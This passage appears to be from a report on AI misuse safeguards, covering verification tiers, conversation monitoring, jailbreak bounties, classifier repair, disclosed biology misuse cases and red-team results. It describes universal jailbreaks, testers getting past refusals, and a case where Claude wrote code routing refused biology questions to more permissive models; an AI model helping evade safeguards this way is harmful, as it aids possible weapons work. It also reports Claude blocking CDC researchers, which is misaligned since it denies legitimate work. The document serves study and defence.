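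Suppose 1 in a million verified virologists is malicious, and blocking a request costs $100 in lost work. A malicious virologist has the skill and the laboratory to use the answer, so suppose that answering one causes $100,000 of damage on average. Answering a verified virologist then causes 10 cents of damage on average, compared with the $100 cost of blocking. The developer should answer unless more than about 1 in 1,000 verified virologists are malicious.

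That leaves plenty of room for error in judging people, but less as the possible damage grows. If answering a malicious virologist did $100 million of expected damage, the limit would be 1 in a million, and verification would barely justify an answer. This is one reason to keep blocking the most dangerous requests even from verified users.

### Early exemptions and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it let some customers use models without the new classifiers. Anthropic vetted these customers by hand, checking whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it followed company policies and how well it protected information. Outside contractors watched public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

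In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model in this way, offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. TensorFeed, a technology site, described it as a $100 million programme with about 12 vetted partners and linked it to 271 repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. Every partner had the same level of access.

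The next version, Mythos 5, came out in June alongside the public Fable 5. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations even after the US government lifted its export controls, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company replaced that level on 6 October with three tiers, which also include Mythos.

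| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

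Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also give evidence of its competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

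Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems involved and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, since most operators need help with defence.

No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service until it fails), physical damage or the mass destruction of data. The biology safeguards also stay on. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be mistakenly blocked from doing work their tier allows.

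The rules also limit what an approved customer can do for others. Approval covers security work on the customer's own systems and independent research on software flaws. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, and its clients can receive finished work but can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Without these limits, one approved firm could resell access to people Anthropic had never checked.

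The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. By the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and it planned to admit more scientists. Anthropic said that participants would get safeguards designed for professional research and development, with all its other safeguards unchanged. Verification in either biology or cybersecurity therefore gives a user no extra help in the other field.

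### OpenAI's Daybreak and its biology programme

OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity began as Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic's programme opened. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. More immediately, the leading models were refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

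Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red also covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models that OpenAI built for cybersecurity. OpenAI requires separate approval and stronger verification for Red, and a further approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model.

OpenAI has been slower to loosen safeguards on its most capable general models. On 1 September, it planned to extend the advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra from its first testers to Blue users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that trusted users would eventually be able to use the model to confirm flaws and analyse malicious software. But OpenAI now lists standard safeguards for Blue users on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and fewer refusals only for Red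 users. As an exception, Blue users can get the older GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals if their organisation also has Red approval.

Most Blue users therefore get looser safeguards only on less capable models. This limits the damage if OpenAI approves the wrong person, but on the newest Astra a verified hospital security team faces the same safeguards as an unverified user.

OpenAI gives wider access in biology only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers their biosafety, their security and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation. If the virologist's hospital were approved, she could get a fuller answer about her vaccine.

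Few figures are publicly available on how many people these programmes have admitted. OpenAI has named some of its Daybreak partners, and those listed in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* are mostly large firms, including IBM, Cisco and Accenture. OpenAI says the partners will use the models to protect their customers, so many more organisations could benefit than have direct access.

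### Stolen accounts and malicious insiders

Trusted access creates accounts worth stealing, and Anthropic's conditions deal with theft fairly well. In Defense Access, the keys that a customer's software uses to log in must expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief could use one. Anthropic will stop accepting these keys in that tier from 15 December. The higher tiers require phishing-resistant login methods, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, but organisations themselves attest that they follow others.

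Verified people who turn malicious are a harder problem. The two higher tiers require background checks, which can at most reveal past crimes. Most of the other evidence concerns competence. A certificate in offensive security or a conference talk shows that someone can break into computers, but gives very little indication of whether they would do it illegally.

Verification therefore works best against the novice in Anthropic's ASL-3 argument, who is unlikely to have an institution to vouch for them. Governments are the hardest to stop this way because they can recruit someone inside a legitimate organisation.

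The risk also grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of an account, independently of the others. With 12 organisations of 75 users each, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 9 percent. With 100 organisations of the same size, it is about 53 percent. These figures are invented, and much more would have to go wrong for one such case to cause a catastrophe, but a programme that was safe with a dozen partners needs better checks once it has hundreds.

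Verified users give up anonymity, which should deter some misuse. Anthropic normally requires participants in the cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for abuse. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt for internal work, so Anthropic has less evidence to examine if one of their insiders misuses the model.

### Who can't qualify

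Independent researchers can get some access quickly. In an AppSec Santa post, a researcher reports being blocked by Claude one morning and approved for access the same afternoon. The post describes this as a change from "capability-blind at first contact" to "identity-aware after verification". This is one case from the spring, when the programme had a single level. Individuals can now apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access, however good their record is.

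A small firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. This partly addresses the complaint that such programmes favour big companies, but a one-person firm cannot meet the two-tester requirement. Background checks, managed devices and certificates also cost proportionately more for a small business than for a large company such as IBM.

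Nationality has also limited access. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. The cybersecurity programme now accepts passports and national identity cards. But a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must go through a review involving the US government, and it may not want that government to know which of its systems need testing.

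A poorly funded laboratory may have no service agreement with OpenAI and no formal biosafety programme to show the company. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of such laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers working with dangerous materials outside standard safety rules. Most of them have harmless or unclear intentions, but they may cause accidents. That risk makes excluding them easier to defend than excluding a freelance security tester, although an outbreak may start in a country where few laboratories could pass the checks.

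Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world, but recipients still need verification before Anthropic loosens the biology safeguards for them.

Developers can also give people the results of a restricted model without letting them prompt it freely. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1. The product could help a small company that wouldn't qualify for Red Team Access, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the model for other work.

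### Who should do the vetting

The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares these programmes to the checks banks make on their customers. Banks learn each customer's normal activity, then look harder at anyone who departs from it or does risky business. The post questions whether Anthropic adopted similar checks out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability when someone uses AI in an attack. Either motive could lead to the same checks, so we can't infer the motive from the checks alone.

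Banks check their customers under laws that regulators enforce, whereas AI companies write their own criteria for wider access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the published procedure offers no appeal outside the company.

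Outside bodies already do some of the vetting. Anthropic accepts accreditation from CREST, an international association of security testers, and from CHECK, a British government scheme. Companies could go further and let a professional body or public agency decide who qualifies, with published criteria and a right of appeal. One credential could then work for several developers' models, so a small firm would not have to repeat the process. But a shared credential would also be more valuable to steal, and one mistaken approval could give an attacker wider access to all those models.

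Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision on access, since they can see how an account behaves and cut it off within minutes. An agency could still decide who is eligible and hear appeals, while the developer kept the power to suspend an account in an emergency. If the US government alone made these decisions, the virologist's access would depend on American foreign policy whenever she worked abroad. Each country's health and cybersecurity agencies could instead vet its own citizens, but developers and the US government would have to agree on which countries' approvals to trust.

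## Monitoring, account bans and repair after a breach

Developers keep looking for misuse after the model has answered. This lets them interrupt a project that needs many more answers and find out which safeguard failed, though they can't take back the answer already given. Anthropic's ASL-3 argument depends on staff finding and fixing most jailbreaks quickly.

### Searching stored conversations

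Classifiers that read stored conversations can be slower and more powerful than those that screen live requests, which have to be fast and use little compute. Anthropic uses the slower kind to find jailbreaks that people are already using and to estimate how often new ones appear.

Software can also compare stored requests with one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of abuse that the company disrupted, in which a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but together they served a scheme to get European goods around trade controls. People who probe the safeguards may also send hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, software can recognise this pattern only by analysing the requests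 together.

When software flags a conversation, a person may read it. Anthropic's staff normally can't read the conversations the company stores for business customers, but a flag allows a small group of approved reviewers to do so. Each time they look, their access is recorded in a log they can't alter. OpenAI also uses human reviewers, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent.

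### Stricter treatment, bans and referrals

When the evidence against a user is too weak for a ban, OpenAI can leave the account open but apply the stricter refusals and wider monitoring that it introduced with GPT-6 Astra.

A security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly labels high risk would then get more refusals, perhaps without knowing why. When OpenAI announced the measure, it did not explain how it identifies high-risk accounts or how a user could challenge the label.

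When OpenAI finds a serious violation of its rules on violence, it may close the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It sometimes refers cases to the police, and it reviews appeals against its decisions. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when they learned that reviewers could pass their conversations to the police. Few people would object to a referral over a planned mass killing, but reviewers also have to judge fiction, jokes and angry remarks.

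Developers also use banned accounts to improve their safeguards. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their users' actions with a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to detect the riskiest patterns. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyze, so it covers some attackers' methods and can't be used to estimate how much abuse Anthropic missed.

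Attackers sometimes use other people's accounts. Anthropic's September report describes a group of extortionists who stole keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have revealed the thieves, but a sudden change in how the key was used might have.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. In 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its CBRN classifiers, paying more for those that worked on more questions and drew out better answers. It calculated that a skilled tester who earned the top reward in 50 hours would make $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in biology. OpenAI (2026) raised its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000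 in July and made the programme permanent. Anthropic has a separate programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic gives participants in its biology programme free access to its latest model with the live classifiers. Their attempts to jailbreak it also test the monitoring, since Anthropic can check whether its software detected a jailbreak that a participant later reported.

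The rewards have to compete with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere. Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets, partly to learn whether universal jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's participants need its permission to publish even a jailbreak it has already fixed. This keeps working attacks away from the public, but it also means outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks people have found or how long each one lasted.

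### Repairing the classifier

Retraining a classifier on artificial variations of a reported jailbreak should protect against more than the original prompt. For example, if a classifier meant to block bread recipes missed one disguised request, developers could retrain it on requests that use the same disguise for rolls, bagels and pizza dough. The classifier should then recognise the disguise whatever the recipe.

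Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its previous red-teaming. It split them in half by date, generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

Splitting the prompts by date made the test more realistic, because in practice staff learn from past attacks and have to stop future ones. But all the prompts came from the same red-teaming effort, so many of the later attacks probably resembled earlier ones. The result is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly repair a familiar kind of weakness, but little evidence that it can do the same for a completely new kind.

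Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. If it didn't, frequent repairs would gradually block more of biologists' harmless questions.

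Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its safeguards to stop a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness would take weeks or months to fix. It also forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than 1 day in 5 to 10. If each repair takes 5 days, a limit of 1 day in 10 allows one such jailbreak every 50 days. A weakness that took 60 days to fix would use up the allowance for 600 days, so the forecast depends heavily on how rare fundamental weaknesses are.

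OpenAI has a rapid-response team on duty around the clock. The company also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which makes a new release less likely to bring back an old weakness.

### The five biology cases

In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. It knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by any company. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm.

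In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering the chikungunya virus, which is carried by mosquitoes and can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The changes affected how well the virus spread and evaded immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

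Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform disguised their location and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store customers' conversations. The platform's developers arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found.

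The operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers or reports from the chikungunya project, so Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

Also in May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but the experiments could also create a pandemic strain. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical.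 The classifiers limited the help the researcher could get, but the exchanges continued for several weeks despite the monitoring.

**Orthopoxviruses.** The third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project aimed to understand how these viruses disable the body's defences, and to weaken a virus by removing one of the genes responsible. The classifiers allowed the request because it focused on weakening the virus, although someone could use the same knowledge to preserve or strengthen it.

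A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and software to generate improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also included starting points for molecules that cause paralysis. The researcher's citations showed an awareness that protein design is dual-use.

**Toxins.** Another researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

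Anthropic's classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the two researchers in May for using Claude from an unsupported region, so the bans don't mean it found that either was working on a weapon.

### Why Anthropic could not determine intent

A grant application describes what scientists plan to do, and the plan may be the same whether they want a vaccine or a weapon. The scientists may not know the final purpose themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

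The attempts at concealment are also ambiguous. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless work. A vague progress report may reflect ordinary confidentiality. The military institute is a stronger warning sign, but armies also pay for vaccine research.

Anthropic chose to act despite the uncertainty because missing a real weapons project could lead to great harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The newspaper's description of the cases as "potential plots" by scientists goes further than the evidence, since Anthropic had not established that anyone was plotting.

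Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. An investigator who relied on nationality or employer alone would therefore mostly suspect innocent people. Withholding the scientists' names protected them from public accusation, though they still lost their accounts.

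It also means the public can't check the cases and has to take Anthropic's word for what the conversations contained. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims that "cannot be verified". The company chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. It also concluded from them that safe access to advanced biology requires verified users and data retention, policies it had already adopted and some of its customers disliked. The account may still be true, and some details are embarrassing to Anthropic, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help with the code.

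The cyber cases in the same report are easier to check. Anthropic published web domains and other traces that security teams can look for in their own records, and Microsoft had already described one group's method of stealing data in July. OpenAI and Google have publicised attempts to copy their models through distillation, but neither had published biology cases that Anthropic knew of. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with other AI companies and government authorities, so they may be able to confirm parts of that case privately. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models for safety, but such reviews would not show whether a company had described its users' conversations accurately.

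### Keeping data for 30 days

Monitoring over time requires storing conversations, which many businesses had paid to avoid. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from customers with zero-retention agreements. It keeps flagged material longer if a safety investigation requires it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but said that the company needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks.

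Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that Anthropic alone decides what risk is acceptable for its customers' research and security teams, without real public governance. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have legal duties that restrict who may see their records, so a promise that Anthropic's staff will rarely look at them may not be enough.

In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay in storage the customer controls or are encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but can't read the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention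 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's policy.

In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software analyses it and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them without Anthropic's involvement. The change does not apply to everyone, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called it a reversal. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention is still the default for Fable 5.2, but eligible organisations can have zero retention for internal work until the new system is ready.

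Even a 30-day retention period may be too short to reveal the long projects that Anthropic's ASL-3 argument is about. If someone spread their questions evenly over six months, Anthropic would never hold more than about a sixth of them at once, unless an early flag led it to keep them longer.

Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's keys or an employee is misusing the model, since the customer wants to stop both, but it works badly when the customer is evading the safeguards. The platform in the chikungunya case had hidden its users' conversations behind a zero-retention service, and its users were still reaching Claude through such services after the bans. If a company like that qualified, it would receive the warnings about users it had helped avoid detection. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing carefully which organisations qualify, and its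 real-time classifiers still check those organisations' requests.

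## How safeguards are tested and what the tests show

Developers learn from monitoring about safeguards that have already failed. To find out beforehand how hard their safeguards are to break, they invite people to attack them, which is called red-teaming. The results are the main evidence developers offer that their safeguards work, but different testers have reported very different figures.

### Inside a red-team trial

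Suppose the bread developer wants to test its classifiers. It writes eight questions that a would-be baker needs answered, such as how long to let a loaf rise, and offers money to anyone who gets the guarded model to answer them. It is mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, so it pays the most for a jailbreak that works on all eight questions.

To score the answers, the developer asks a helpful-only model, the version without safeguards, the same questions and lists the details that keep appearing in its answers. For a question about baking, these might include an oven temperature or a ratio of flour to water. Another language model then counts how many of these details appear in the tester's answer. If the helpful-only model usually gives eight details and the pass mark is half, the tester's answer needs four. Without this comparison, an answer that discusses baking but gives no useful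 instructions could count as a successful attack.

In the trials that Cunningham and colleagues ran at Anthropic, an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's answer. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the trial. In the later trials, each answer with at least three-quarters of the helpful-only model's detail raised the payment by a further 5 percent, so testers had a reason to keep improving answers that had already passed.

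The researchers measured effort in hours and attempts. Testers reported how long they spent developing an attack, and the researchers estimated total hours from the system's logs. They counted attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, because some people may have joined to use the model for other work.

### Anthropic's results

In an early study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then ran a public challenge in 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

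Even these four could not answer every new question quickly. After answering seven, they still needed at least three hours of active effort for the last one. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker gets no such feedback and may not discover that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails, so in this respect the trial was easier than a real attack.

The answers that passed also contained less detail than the helpful-only model's. They averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for the helpful-only model, although they scored slightly higher on one question. Anthropic acknowledges that testers moved on as soon as they passed, which partly explains the gap.

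Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of quality more directly by asking Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. An attacker who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would get poor guidance from such a model. But the researchers warn that attackers can probably develop other attacks that weaken the model less.

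In January 2026, the same researchers reported trials of four classifier systems, from the older pair of separate classifiers to the design that screens every exchange with a probe.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Attempts per vulnerability | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | about 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 1 |
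| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | about 114,000 | 0 |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0 |

The newest system has the best rate, but that rate depends on a single discovery. If every attempt had the same small chance of success and the newest system were only as strong as the oldest, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would find at most one about 12 percent of the time. If the newest system were only as strong as the cascade, they would find at most one about 48 percent of the time. The trials are therefore fair evidence that the newest system is better than the oldest, but little evidence that it is better than the cascade.

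Before testing the cascade, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave testers practice questions with the scoring rules. The higher reward and the practice material should have led testers to find more vulnerabilities, so those two changes don't explain the improvement. The new questions might explain it if it was harder to get the model to answer them.

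The zero for the cascade covers only findings from the reward programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also said that the jailbroken systems give forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would, which is a much less reassuring result than Anthropic's.

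The institute also found that some safeguards had improved quickly. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. They used an attack that was already public on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether a working attack is public. If someone published the second attack, others might be able to break the safeguards in minutes until the developer repaired them.

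The successful attacks got the two models to comply with 98 and 89 percent of the harmful requests. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

Breaking the biological safeguards took about 30 minutes on one company's recent model and five hours on another's. Even on a single model, the institute needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biology but only 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request. More capable models were hardly any safer in a public competition, where differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into them.

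In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, uses this variation to explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. A company can report that its biological safeguards are hard to break while people on social media report that they got the same model to write something offensive in minutes, and both reports can be true. Davies calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric" and says that defenders are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

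Seven hours is much less than the average of 50 that the four winners of Anthropic's challenge needed, but the figures are hard to compare because the institute's testers do this work every day and the two groups attacked different systems with different questions. Government testers may also know more about how a system works. CyberScoop reports that they found a universal jailbreak of Claude so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic said it had learned from the work that deeper access could help such testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

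The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ordinary chatbots. GAO reports in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini each produced, in under 12 hours, feasible information for planning an attack. Two of the plans involved explosives and two the electrical grid. The platforms responded to GAO's requests with refusals, deletions or account suspensions, but GAO got around these safeguards every time.

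GAO's tests did not cover chemical or biological weapons, so they provide little evidence about the classifiers that companies build for those weapons. The results are consistent with the UK institute's finding that protection is much weaker on other subjects. They also suggest that the narrow focus of the strongest classifiers leaves some serious risks less protected, since some of the plans aimed at mass casualties.

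### Comparisons between models

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) compared ten models from five companies. The researchers gave every model the same 380 prompts, each in a plain form and two disguised forms. Most were requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers 13 percent of the time and Mistral Small 94 percent. On the researchers' own 200 prompts, plain requests succeeded 33.8 percent of the time and the more effective disguise 86 percent.

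A gap that wide is probably real, and it shows that some companies were doing far more than others in the spring of 2025. The exact percentages are less reliable. Graders also sorted answers into eight finer types, but the success rates reflect only whether an answer was safe or unsafe, and an answer could count as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful content from the prompt. The paper also contains careless errors, such as listing the wrong authors for a well-known safety test. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company.

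Cisco, a networking equipment company, also sells AI security products, including a service that attacks customers' AI systems to find weaknesses. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) promotes this service. Alarming results may help Cisco sell such services, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

For Cisco's own study, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested companies' closed models in two ways. In one, the attacker sent a single message. In the other, the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies. SiliconANGLE (2026) published these success rates for five of the models:

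| Model | Single message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova was almost the worst of the five on single messages but the best in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that results on the two tests differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half the models in the study. A buyer who saw only one column could easily choose the wrong model. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the table is more useful as a warning about test methods than as a current ranking.

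In July, the press reported that Cisco had also tested biological weapons questions. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had obtained information about such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. According to the headline, success rates "hit 88%". That number matches Grok's result in the May study, and Grok was not one of the three chatbots, so it is probably not a success rate for biological weapons questions. Getting some information in five turns is also much easier than getting detailed answers to eight questions in a row.

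### Why the success rates differ so much

Some of the difference comes from how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose a jailbreak of the bread model works on any given question 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A tester who counts single answers would report a success rate of 80 percent, while one who requires all eight answers on the first try would report 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. With five tries at each question, the chance of getting all eight rises to 99.7 percent. All three figures are correct. The last is the most relevant to an attacker who needs many answers and can keep trying, though the attacker would also have to recognise which answers were right.

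The meaning of a block rate depends on the test questions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its biological classifiers on two established sets of questions and on questions from its own trial of attack planning. The classifiers blocked 64.6 percent of the first set, 72.3 percent of the second and everything in the third. The two established sets omit the most hazardous material, so a good classifier should allow some of their questions. Counting every unblocked question as a failure would make the safeguard look much weaker than it was.

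The grading method can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. A grader who checks only whether the model refused will count vague or false answers as successful attacks. A grader who requires half the detail the helpful-only model gives will not count an answer with only one or two facts, even if those were the facts a trained chemist was missing.

Success rates also don't show how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Constantin's article about Cisco also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a safeguard can fail to stop attackers and still obstruct the people it is meant to protect.

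### A safety case, claim by claim

None of these figures shows directly whether a model is safe enough to release. A tester may need 50 hours to break a safeguard, but someone still has to judge whether 50 hours would stop an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff at the UK institute, describes how a developer could make this judgment from test results. Its hypothetical developer's main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the model does not raise expected harm above a set limit. That claim depends on three others.

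1. The model can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route to a weapon.
2. As long as the safeguards and the promised procedures are in place, the risk from that route stays below the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is on sale.

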